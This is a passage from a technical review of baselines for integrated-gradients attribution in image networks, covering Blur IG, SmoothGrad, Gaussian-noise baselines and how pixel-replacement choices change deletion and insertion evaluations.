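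Later papers have handled this in different ways. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measure insertion and deletion against a blurred copy with $s = 10$. One of the methods they compare also starts from a blurred photograph, which may give it an advantage. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tests an attribution method for VMamba, an image network, on 1,000 photographs. Its main test, fixed in advance, replaces pixels with the mean colour, and a second test uses blurred pixels instead, also at $s = 10$. The new method beat IG with a noise baseline in both tests, so at least that result doesn't depend on which of the two replacements is used.

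Another option is to choose replacement values that don't stand out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills in removed pixels with noisy linear estimates, which are much harder for a trained detector to tell from original pixels than a fixed value is. In tests of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this made the results of different evaluation strategies more consistent.

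Sturmfels and colleagues give other reasons for caution about their experiment. They call the settings of 20 and 1 somewhat arbitrary and would have liked to compare many values. Giving every method 500 samples may also be unfair, since averages over random baselines take longer to converge than a single constant baseline. They repeat an objection by Hooker and colleagues that an image with replaced pixels is out of distribution, so the output may fall because the image is unusual rather than because it has lost useful features. They add that the images along IG's path are out of distribution too.

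Hooker and colleagues propose retraining the network on the altered images, but this can give a correct explanation a poor score. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information and a model uses only the first. A correct attribution method gives all the credit to the first feature. When that feature is removed, the retrained model uses the second and stays accurate, so the explanation fails the test. Sturmfels and colleagues end without naming a best baseline.

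### Blur Integrated Gradients

Using a blurred baseline requires choosing how wide the blur should be. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) use a range of widths instead of a single one. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), starts with a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it, collecting gradients at each step.

Let $L(u, \alpha)$ be the value of pixel $u$ after a blur of strength $\alpha$:

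$$L(u,\alpha) = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\, e^{-\lVert v\rVert^2/\alpha}\; x(u - v)$$

The sum runs over all offsets $v$ on the pixel grid. Comparing the exponent with the kernel in the previous section gives $\alpha = 2s^2$. The score of pixel $u$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(u) = \int_{\alpha=\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L)}{\partial L(u,\alpha)}\;\frac{\partial L(u,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

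The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to the pixel at the current stage of sharpening. The second is the rate at which the pixel's value changes with the blur. In ordinary IG, that rate is the constant $x_i - x'_i$, so it is written outside the integral.

The printed paper has two small mistakes. The kernel's exponent contains the pixel's position instead of the offset, and the sum that approximates the integral lacks a minus sign. Implementing the sum as printed gives every score the wrong sign, because it adds up the changes from sharp to blurred.

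The two paths differ in the order in which detail returns. On the straight line from a blurred copy, all detail comes back at the same time. A stripe pattern that keeps the share $H(\omega)$ of its contrast in the blurred copy has contrast $t + (1-t)H(\omega)$ after a fraction $t$ of the line. On the blur path, coarse patterns come back first:

| Period of the pattern | Blurred copy, $s = 20$ | Halfway along the straight line | On the blur path, at $s = 5$ |
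|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| 50 pixels | 4% | 52% | 82% |
| 200 pixels | 82% | 91% | 99% |

This order lets Blur IG show the level of detail at which a network detects a class. Xu and colleagues compare two ImageNet classes for Inception-ResNet-v2. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution accumulates as the blur width falls from 6 to 3 pixels. For "maltese dog", most accumulates as the width falls from 3 to 0. At a width of 3, a pattern with a period of 10 pixels keeps only 17% of its contrast, so the network seems to need detail at about this scale or finer to recognise the breed. The dogs and bridges take up about the same share of the frame in these photographs, so object size alone doesn't explain the difference.

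For a linear model, however, Blur IG gives the same scores as IG with the most blurred image as its baseline, including the zeros inside large uniform objects. The slope is always $w_i$, so the integral is $w_i$ times the total change in the pixel's value, which is the sharp value minus the most blurred one.

With a nonlinear network, the two methods can differ. A pixel's value may move away from its final value during the sharpening and then return, which can give the pixel a nonzero score. But if the blur from the edge of a region never reaches a pixel inside it, that pixel's value stays constant along the whole path, so its score is zero for any network.

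Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Blur IG is biased towards shape. In their photograph of a baboon, IG with a greyscale copy as the baseline highlights the pink face and bottom, IG with a black baseline highlights the light parts, and Blur IG follows the outline of the head and limbs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes Blur IG maps as dominated by boundary artifacts, because the blurred path emphasizes high-contrast edges and the gradients respond mainly along the silhouette. The paper proposes a competing method and supports this claim with a set of example images, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic above.

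Emphasising edges may be appropriate. According to Xu and colleagues, single pixels are never influential in images or sound, and the information is almost always in edges, textures or frequencies. If a network relies on edges, a map of edges describes it well. But the method also favours edges when the network relies on colour, as the brightness detector does, and readers can't tell from the map alone which kind of network produced it.

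### The scale-space argument

Xu and colleagues justify the blur path with scale-space theory, a branch of image processing that studies a picture together with all its smoothed versions. They worry that the images along a path might contain features that the photograph doesn't have. The output could then change because an object was accidentally added, and the explanation would point to something that isn't in the photograph.

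Their main condition is called causality. As the blur increases, a local maximum of brightness must not become brighter, and a local minimum must not become darker. Gaussian blur satisfies the condition because it follows the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$ measures how much brighter or darker a point's surroundings are than the point itself. At a local maximum the surroundings are no brighter, so the Laplacian is negative or zero and the brightness can't rise. By the same reasoning, the brightness can't fall at a local minimum.

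Applying a Gaussian blur to the curve $x^2 + 1$ gives $x^2 + 1 + s^2$, which raises the minimum from 1 to $1 + s^2$, as causality requires. Fading the curve to black lowers the minimum from 1 towards 0, which violates causality even though no new minima appear. Fading it into random noise creates new maxima and minima all along the curve. Xu and colleagues blame this for the spurious marks outside the starfish in one of their IG maps with a random baseline.

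They also cite a theorem by Tony Lindeberg about blurs that apply the same kernel everywhere. Only the Gaussian has all four of these properties: it satisfies causality, it is symmetric, it varies continuously with the scale, and two blurs in a row give the same result as one blur of their combined strength.

Gaussian blurring can create a new maximum in two dimensions, though never in one, so the guarantee is narrower than "no new features". If brightness is pictured as height, an image might contain a narrow ridge that climbs steadily from a low hill to a high one, so that only the high hill has a summit. Blurring lowers the narrow ridge faster than the broad hills, which can leave the low hill with its own summit. This doesn't violate causality, because no existing maximum became brighter.

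The condition also concerns pixel brightness, not the network output being explained. A network can assign a blurred image to a class for which the sharp image gave little evidence. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the label that most often came just before "lemon" on the blur path was "ping-pong ball". Blurring had removed the texture that distinguishes the two, and the score for the wrong class rose even though the blur only destroyed information.

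### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues used such intermediate labels to measure how natural a path is. For 50 correctly classified photographs in each of 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong label the network predicted before the right one. They measured how far apart the two labels are in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "maltese" is below "dog" and "dog" is below "animal". The average distance was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline.

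The gap is small. The statistical test of whether it exceeds 0.25 steps only just passed, with a result of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. The measure is also debatable. For lemons, IG did better on average, and its most frequent wrong label was "jackfruit", which is also a fruit, while a ping-pong ball only looks like a lemon.

A second experiment checked whether the maps pick out regions that people had marked. It used 9,684 ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects and 141 photographs of retinas with outlines of the damage from diabetes. It measured agreement with AUC, the chance that a pixel inside the marked region scores higher than one outside, and F1, which balances missed pixels against falsely marked ones. Higher is better for both.

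| Method | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

On ImageNet, Blur IG beat every version of IG but lost to Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, and to XRAI, which adds up IG scores over segments of the image. Xu and colleagues say that Blur IG does better than these two on the retinal images, and it does on both AUC and F1. However, it leads IG by only 0.003 on AUC and has a lower F1 than all three versions of IG. The experiment measures only whether a map matches what people marked, and a network may rely on something else.

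In one example, Inception-ResNet-v2 correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Blur IG marked the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and IG marked the top of the container. When Xu and colleagues tested containers of similar shape and colour without a packaging label, the network classified them as "water jug", so the label probably mattered.

They also applied the method to sound, using a network that tags audio clips with 635 kinds of event. Its input is a spectrogram, a grid that shows the strength of each frequency over time. As the blur increased on a violin recording, the top prediction went from violin to synthesizer to singing bowl, and eventually to silence. Blur IG gave different explanations for two tags of the same clip. For "violin", the higher frequencies contributed positively and the lower ones slightly negatively, at a ratio of about 19 to −1, while for "music" the pattern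 was reversed.

### The maximum blur and the pixel grid

Blur IG in effect uses a baseline, although Xu and colleagues present it as removing the need for one. The path in the formula begins at infinite blur, but a program has to use a finite maximum, which they advise making large enough to leave no information in the image. By completeness, the scores add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for this starting image, so the starting image has the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients.

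People pick the maximum blur width by hand. *FRInGe* runs Blur IG with 100 points, starting from a width of 10 pixels, which leaves large shapes visible. The choice probably affects the maps, because Murphy and Shrestha found that, on average over 100 photographs, Blur IG collects most of its attribution early on the path, when the image is still far from the original.

A very large maximum blur width also makes fine detail harder to capture. The sum in the paper takes equal steps in $\alpha$, which is proportional to the square of the blur width. If the path starts at a width of 10, only about nine of 100 steps fall below a width of 3, where the network recognised the maltese dog. If it starts at a width of 50, fewer than one in 200 steps falls there, so the sum requires many more steps or a different spacing.

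Google Cloud's explanation tool offers a simpler version that follows a straight line from a blurred image to the original. Its documentation cites Blur IG as the motivation, but the method is that of Sturmfels and colleagues. The user sets the blur width, and if none is set, the tool uses a black baseline.

Blur IG also requires a definition of which features are adjacent. Causality depends on this definition because a local maximum is a pixel brighter than its neighbours. Adjacency is defined in the spectrogram, but one axis measures time and the other frequency. A blur width of 3 means three 10-millisecond time steps along one axis and three frequency bands along the other. Nothing in the data establishes that these distances are equal, so treating them as equal is a choice.

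Xu and colleagues state that their conditions rely on the geometry of the input, whereas the symmetry axiom behind ordinary IG ignores where features are located. They argue that this axiom makes sense only for inputs without a geometry, such as language.

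## The image plus Gaussian noise as a baseline

Adding Gaussian noise to an image doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, because each pixel gets its own random draw. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) used noisy copies of a photograph to clean up gradient maps. Sturmfels and colleagues later used such copies as baselines for integrated gradients (IG). An IG score averaged over noisy baselines measures a different property of a model than a gradient averaged over noisy copies.

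### SmoothGrad

A gradient map marks each pixel with the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel. For photographs, these maps look speckled, with high values at seemingly random pixels. The speckle might be accurate, since a network could rely on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues proposed instead that the slopes fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, too faint for a person to see. The predicted label stayed correct throughout, but the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably.

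A one-variable function shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = 3x + 0.1\sin(100x)$$

The sine term changes the output by at most 0.1, but it makes the slope $3 + 10\cos(100x)$, which ranges from −7 to 13. The gradient at any one point is therefore a poor estimate of the overall slope of 3.

SmoothGrad averages the slope over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon^{j})}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon^{j}\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

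The notation $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ means every feature gets an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the example, averaging over noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ multiplies the cosine by $e^{-12.5}$, so the average slope equals 3.0000 to four decimal places.

That factor comes from the same formula as the contrast of stripes after a blur, with $\sigma$ in place of $s$. The formulas match because SmoothGrad with many samples is a Gaussian convolution of the gradient, as *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as the gradient of a smoothed model. SmoothGrad smooths over pixel values, not positions in the image, so it never averages a pixel's score with its neighbour's.

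We can also compute the SmoothGrad average without gradients. According to *GLIME* (2023), it equals $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i f(x+\epsilon)]$, the slope of the best linear fit to the model's outputs on noisy copies. If raising a pixel tends to raise the output, the output tends to be higher when $\epsilon_i$ is positive, so the average is positive.

Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps from Inception v3, an image classifier, when the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, or about 26 to 51 if the values run from 0 to 255. Using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they found the maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or IG, especially for objects on a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye because no one knows the correct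 map for a photograph.

### Centring the noise on the image

Sturmfels and colleagues define the Gaussian-noise baseline as $x' = x + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from the same distribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one random number for each pixel and colour channel.
2. Add the numbers to the image, and keep the result within the valid range of pixel values.
3. Run integrated gradients from this noisy copy to the original image.
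4. Repeat with new draws and average the scores.

The repetition is necessary because a single draw can also miss important pixels. Where $\epsilon_i$ is close to zero, the baseline nearly equals the input, so the pixel gets almost no score.

Running IG with 100 steps for each of 500 baselines would take 50,000 gradient evaluations. Sturmfels and colleagues instead use the expected-gradients shortcut, which evaluates the gradient at one random point on the line between each baseline and the image, for a total of 500 evaluations.

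To get the score for one draw, we can substitute $x' = x + \epsilon$ into the IG formula. The factor in front becomes $x_i - x'_i = -\epsilon_i$. The point on the line becomes $x + \epsilon + \alpha(x - x - \epsilon) = x + (1-\alpha)\epsilon$. The score is therefore

$$\phi_i = -\epsilon_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x+(1-\alpha)\epsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sturmfels and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. Their derivation correctly gives $x' - x = \epsilon$, but IG multiplies by $x - x'$. A program that followed the printed version would reverse the sign of every score, and a completeness check would catch the mistake because the scores would add up to $f(x') - f(x)$ instead of $f(x) - f(x')$. The minus sign matters even though the noise is symmetric, because replacing $\epsilon$ with $-\epsilon$ also changes the sign inside the gradient.

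The slip does not affect maps of absolute values, such as those Sturmfels and colleagues plot, but it matters when people read the sign. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* gives the example of a network that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by brain volumes. If a larger hippocampus pushes the prediction towards "healthy", its score should be positive, and a reversed sign would suggest disease.

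### Comparison with SmoothGrad times input

Some gradient methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. Smilkov and colleagues think this makes sense for a linear model, where weight times value is a feature's contribution to the output. But they warn that black pixels never show up in the attribution map if black is encoded as 0, and that edges in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradients have none.

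Sturmfels and colleagues compare their method with this variant of SmoothGrad, which averages $(x_i + \epsilon_i)\,\partial f(x+\epsilon)/\partial x_i$. They call the two methods quite similar but note that they differ in the multiplier and in the point where the gradient is taken. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | Gaussian-noise baseline | SmoothGrad times input |
|---|---|---|
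| Multiplier | $-\epsilon_i$ | $x_i + \epsilon_i$ |
| Where the program takes the gradient | a random point between $x$ and $x + \epsilon$ | $x + \epsilon$ |
| Average score in a linear model | 0 | $w_i x_i$ |
| Sum of the average scores | $f(x)$ minus the average of $f(x+\epsilon)$ | no fixed total |

The larger difference is in the multiplier. In SmoothGrad times input, the multiplier is the pixel's value plus noise, which averages to the pixel's value. With the noisy baseline, the multiplier is only noise, so it averages to zero.

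### What averaging leaves

For a linear model, expected gradients gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times the difference between $x_i$ and that feature's mean under the baseline distribution. Here that mean is $x_i$ itself, so every feature's attribution averages to zero, whatever its weight.

Sturmfels and colleagues don't work out the average for nonlinear models, but we can derive it from Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the lemma to find a closed form for SmoothGrad. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a smooth function $h$, it gives

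$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i\,h(\epsilon)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h(\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon_i}\right]$$

Write $t$ for $1-\alpha$, and let $h(\epsilon)$ be the slope $\partial f(x+t\epsilon)/\partial x_i$. Its derivative with respect to $\epsilon_i$ is $t$ times the second derivative of $f$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i] = -\sigma^2\int_0^1 t\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x+t\epsilon)}{\partial x_i^2}\right]dt \;\approx\; -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

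The approximation holds when $f$ is smooth and $\sigma$ is small, because the second derivative then hardly changes over the range of the noise. Averaging over the noise cancels the slope term, leaving only the curvature term.

As an example, take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$. For one noisy baseline, the scores are $\phi_1 = -3\epsilon_1$ and $\phi_2 = -2x_2\epsilon_2 - \epsilon_2^2$. Over many draws they average to 0 and $-\sigma^2$. At the point (2, 1), where the output is 7, and with $\sigma = 0.1$, the methods give these values:

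| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG with a baseline of zeros | 6 | 1 |
| IG with one noisy baseline (standard deviation of the score) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average over noisy baselines | 0 | −0.01 |
| Average of the absolute scores | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 6 | 2.02 |

Against a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ accounts for 6 of the 7 units of output, but its average score over noisy baselines is zero. A single noisy baseline gives it a random score with a standard deviation of $3\sigma$, whose sign depends only on whether the noise raised or lowered $x_1$. Averaging also removes interactions. In the product $x_1x_2$, both features have an average score of zero because the product is linear in each.

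An average over a limited number of draws won't be exactly zero. After 500 draws, the average score of $x_1$ has a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.013$, which is larger than the true average of $x_2$. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 90,000 draws. The error is proportional to the slope, so a map that averages 500 draws and then takes absolute values may partly show a noisy version of the gradient. The map could then look sensible even where the true averages are close to zero.

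By completeness, the averaged scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output on noisy copies. If a network gives "killer whale" a probability of 0.95 for the clean photograph and 0.60 on average for noisy copies, the scores add up to 0.35. They divide this drop in output among the features. That is useful to know about a classifier, but a feature can drive a prediction even when noise in it doesn't lower the average output, as with $x_1$, because the increases and decreases cancel.

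### The case for averaging over noisy copies

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, call a Gaussian around $x$ a common choice of baseline distribution for expected gradients. They argue that it removes the colour bias of a constant baseline, because the noise makes all pixels differ from the baseline by about the same amount.

This is true, but the result also follows from their own mathematics that the linear part of the attribution disappears. They expand the IG score in powers of $\Delta = x' - x$. To second order, their proof gives

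$$\phi_i \approx -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Delta_i + \frac12\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\Delta_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\Delta_i\Delta_j\Big)$$

With independent noise, $\Delta_i$ averages to 0, $\Delta_i^2$ to $\sigma^2$ and $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ to 0, which leaves $-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$, as before. Deng and colleagues don't take this last step.

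They report that expected-gradients maps resemble SmoothGrad maps in most cases, and suggest that the two methods may have a similar theoretical meaning. If they used noisy copies of the image as baselines, the derivation suggests that the meanings differ, because SmoothGrad measures slope and the noisy baseline measures curvature. Leftover sampling error could produce some of the resemblance.

Switching from IG to DeepLIFT or Shapley values doesn't help. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) averages DeepLIFT scores and Shapley values over baselines in the same way, and again names the Gaussian around $x$ as a common choice. For a linear model, both methods give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, as IG does, so their scores also average to zero over this Gaussian.

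The cancellation comes from centring the noise on the explained input, and other methods that use Gaussian noise avoid it:

- *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains a network that detects depression from brain recordings. Its "Gaussian-noise baseline" takes its mean and variance from the training data. For a linear model, the scores average to the weight times the distance from the training mean.
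- GradientShap, a method in the attribution library Captum, adds noise to the input but draws the baseline separately. The noise averages out and the difference between input and baseline remains.
- Smilkov and colleagues also combine SmoothGrad with IG, averaging the IG maps of noisy copies, and report more coherent maps. With a fixed baseline such as black, the scores in a linear model still average to $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

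### Absolute values and flat regions

If a program takes absolute values before averaging, positive and negative scores no longer cancel. For small $\sigma$, the average is about $0.80\,\sigma$ times the absolute slope, which gives the 0.24 and 0.16 in the table. The average measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in a feature would move the output in either direction, but it no longer satisfies completeness or shows the sign.

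Losing the sign may be acceptable for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the gradient for "ball" can be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background, though both are evidence for the class. They got clearer ImageNet maps with absolute values, but found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

A noisy baseline brings back the sensitivity problem that IG was meant to solve. In the one-variable network from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the output is flat at $x = 2$, but a baseline of 0 still gives $x$ the full score of 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a noisy baseline would have to land five standard deviations below the input to reach the region where the output rises, so nearly every draw gives a score of exactly zero. Even with $\sigma = 1$, the average score is only 0.08.

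A faintly noisy photograph also doesn't meet Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation that the model's output for a baseline be near zero. The model's output for the noisy photograph is almost the same as for the original, so there is almost no difference in output to divide among the pixels.

### ReLU networks

Most image networks use ReLU, so their output consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Towards the Unification and Robustness* states Stein's lemma for functions that have a derivative almost everywhere, but omits the requirement that the function have no jumps. The output of a ReLU network meets both conditions, so the lemma holds for it. The derivation above, however, applies the lemma to the slope, which jumps at every kink.

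The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient can make a feature's average score nonzero. Ignoring them would wrongly give an average of zero for every feature, because the network's second derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0$. The score for one draw is 0 if the noise $\epsilon$ is negative and $-\epsilon$ if it is positive, so the average is $-\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx -0.40\sigma$.

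The smoothed model solves this. Let $f_\tau(x)$ be the average output on copies of $x$ with noise level $\tau$. It has no kinks for any $\tau$ above zero, and the exact result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i] = -\sigma^2\int_0^1 t\;\frac{\partial^2 f_{t\sigma}(x)}{\partial x_i^2}\,dt$$

SmoothGrad is the slope of the smoothed model, and the noisy baseline gives its curvature, averaged over noise levels up to $\sigma$. For a single ReLU, the average score depends on how far the input is from the kink:

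| Distance from the kink | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.399\,\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | $-0.083\,\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | $-0.008\,\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | $-0.0004\,\sigma$ |

An input well inside a linear piece still has an average score of zero, but near a kink the average is proportional to $\sigma$, not $\sigma^2$. Smilkov and colleagues observed fluctuating slopes, which suggests that a real image network has many kinks close enough for even faint noise to cross. Its average scores will therefore usually differ from zero, but they reflect changes in slope around the photograph more than the slope itself.

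### Keeping the noise within range

Noise can push a pixel value out of its valid range, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens when SmoothGrad adds 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Every photograph was affected, and 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range. They consider the network's gradients at such values meaningless, and blame those gradients for speckle that remains no matter how many samples SmoothGrad averages.

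A program can clip an out-of-range value to the nearest limit or redraw it until it is valid. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as keeping noisy images between 0 and 1, although the original formula has no such limit. Sturmfels and colleagues say that they truncate the noise and that the baseline approaches uniform random noise as $\sigma$ grows. That behavior fits redrawing, because a very wide bell curve is almost flat across the valid range, so the accepted values are spread almost evenly. Clipping would instead turn nearly every value into 0 or 1, about half of each.

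Both rules shift the average of the baseline for pixels near a limit. The following values are for a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Pixel value | $\sigma$ | Draws out of range | Average after clipping | Average after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Redrawing shifts the average further than clipping does, because it replaces each invalid value with one from inside the range, while clipping sets it to the limit. Clipping also gives a white pixel its original value in half of all draws, and in those draws the pixel's score is zero.

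Because of this shift, linear effects no longer cancel completely. With redrawing and $\sigma = 0.2$, a white pixel with weight $w$ gets an average score of $0.16w$ in a linear model, while a mid-grey pixel still gets zero. As $\sigma$ grows, the average baseline value approaches 0.5 under either rule. A linear model's average scores then approach those from a plain mid-grey baseline, where mid-grey pixels score zero whatever their weight. With strong noise, the range limit can therefore produce much of the linear attribution on a map.

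Zhou and colleagues propose a different remedy for SmoothGrad, called AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel its own noise level, proportional to the pixel's distance from the nearest limit. At their recommended setting, $\sigma_i$ is that distance divided by about 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel gets a noise level of 0.22 and a pixel of 0.9 gets 0.045. A pure black or white pixel gets no noise. This is harmless in SmoothGrad, which still averages the pixel's slope over the noise in the other pixels. In a noisy baseline, however, it would make $x'_i$ equal to $x_i$, so every black or white pixel would score zero.

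### Independence and a common scale

The construction uses no feature adjacency, but it does assume that the errors are independent and that one $\sigma$ suits every feature.

Interactions drop out of the average because the noise is independent across features. If the noise in two features has correlation $\rho$, the average score of each gains the term $-\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. For the product $x_1x_2$, each feature would then get $-\rho\sigma^2/2$ instead of zero. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as are many table columns, so independent noise produces combinations of values that are rare in real data.

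Pixels share a scale, so a single $\sigma$ means the same amount of brightness at every pixel. For the rent model, $\sigma = 1$ means one square metre of floor area and one kilometre of distance, and the scores from a single draw have standard deviations of 12 and 40 euros. If we record the distance in metres and keep $\sigma = 1$, the 40 euros become 4 cents, although the flat and the model are the same. Even for pixels, the setting of 1 that Sturmfels and colleagues used in their ablation tests is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pixel values.

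Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption may also explain why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can rely on a single pixel out of a group. Independent noise breaks this correlation, so no single pixel can represent the group, and the importance spreads across the object.

This is a conjecture, and they present it as one. The network's weights are fixed before anyone explains a prediction, so noise changes only where the program measures the gradients, not which pixels the network learned to use. A linear model has the same gradients everywhere, so a map that highlights one pixel out of a group will still do so under any amount of noise. Smilkov and colleagues' explanation is that averaging removes rapid fluctuations in the gradients, which would reduce speckle even if neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

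An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the noise the same correlation between neighbouring pixels as real photographs have. If independence between pixels causes the smoothness, the maps should become more speckled. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the smoothness may also arise because noise affects the network's response to some textures more than others.

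## How blur and noise compare in recent image tests

Two recent studies each compare about a dozen baselines on networks trained on ImageNet. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) varies the values that replace pixels in tests of attribution maps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* varies the baseline from which the attribution method starts. Only the second study includes a blurred copy of the photograph, and neither adds noise to the photograph, so they give only partial evidence about these two baselines.

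### How replacement values change a ranking

The tests in question are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the pixels one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and adds up the network's score for the class after every step. If $u$ lists the pixels in order of attribution and $\Pi(x, u_{1:i})$ is the photograph with the first $i$ of them replaced, then

$$\text{Deletion}(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big)$$

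A low total means the score fell early, so the map's top-ranked pixels matter. Insertion starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order. For insertion, a high total is better.

Picard and colleagues ran both tests on ResNet50, a convolutional network, with 11 kinds of replacement and 14,000 explanations. Under deletion, the ranking of the attribution methods changed a lot with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a preferred method. The insertion ranking was much more stable. They also tested a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches, with 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable as on ResNet50, and insertion was less stable.

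They don't consider insertion's stability an advantage. On average, about 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score comes from images close to it. Insertion starts with no photograph, so they think it mainly rewards maps that reach images close to the training data in few steps.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking. Picard and colleagues tested this with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They suspect it had looked stable before because the earlier tests lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

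### What the eleven replacements are

| Name | What a deleted pixel becomes |
|---|---|
| Zero, mean, median | a fixed colour, the same for every photograph |
| Random color | one randomly chosen colour |
| Local mean | the average colour of the photograph |
| Uniform, normal | a random draw, from 0 to 1 or from a standard normal distribution |
| Permutation | a pixel from anywhere in the photograph |
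| Local permutation | a pixel from nearby |
| Scramble magnitude, scramble phase | a pixel of a copy with part of its frequency content shuffled |

"Local mean" is a single colour for the whole photograph, which a Gaussian blur approaches only at very large widths. Local permutation is more like a moderate blur, because if the program shuffles a window completely at random, the expected value of every pixel in it is the window's average. But any single shuffle keeps the full contrast, so the result looks like coarse texture rather than an out-of-focus picture.

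The uniform and normal replacements discard the original pixel, whereas the Gaussian-noise baseline $x + \epsilon$ adds noise to it. With invalid values redrawn, this baseline approaches uniform noise only when $\sigma$ is very large. The list therefore includes each baseline only in its extreme case, not at the strengths people use.

### Removing information and staying close to the training data

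Picard and colleagues want replacement values to remove the information a network could use without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. They measure removal by how far the network's average logit, the raw class score before conversion to a probability, falls as replacement values fill the photograph. They also measure how far the altered photograph's internal features in the network are from those of the most similar training image. This distance shows how unusual the image is for that particular network, which may differ from how unusual it looks to a person.

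None of the 11 replacements did well on both measures. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the photographs furthest from the training data. ResNet50V2 also assigned some images made only of replacement values to a class with high confidence, even though such images appear empty.

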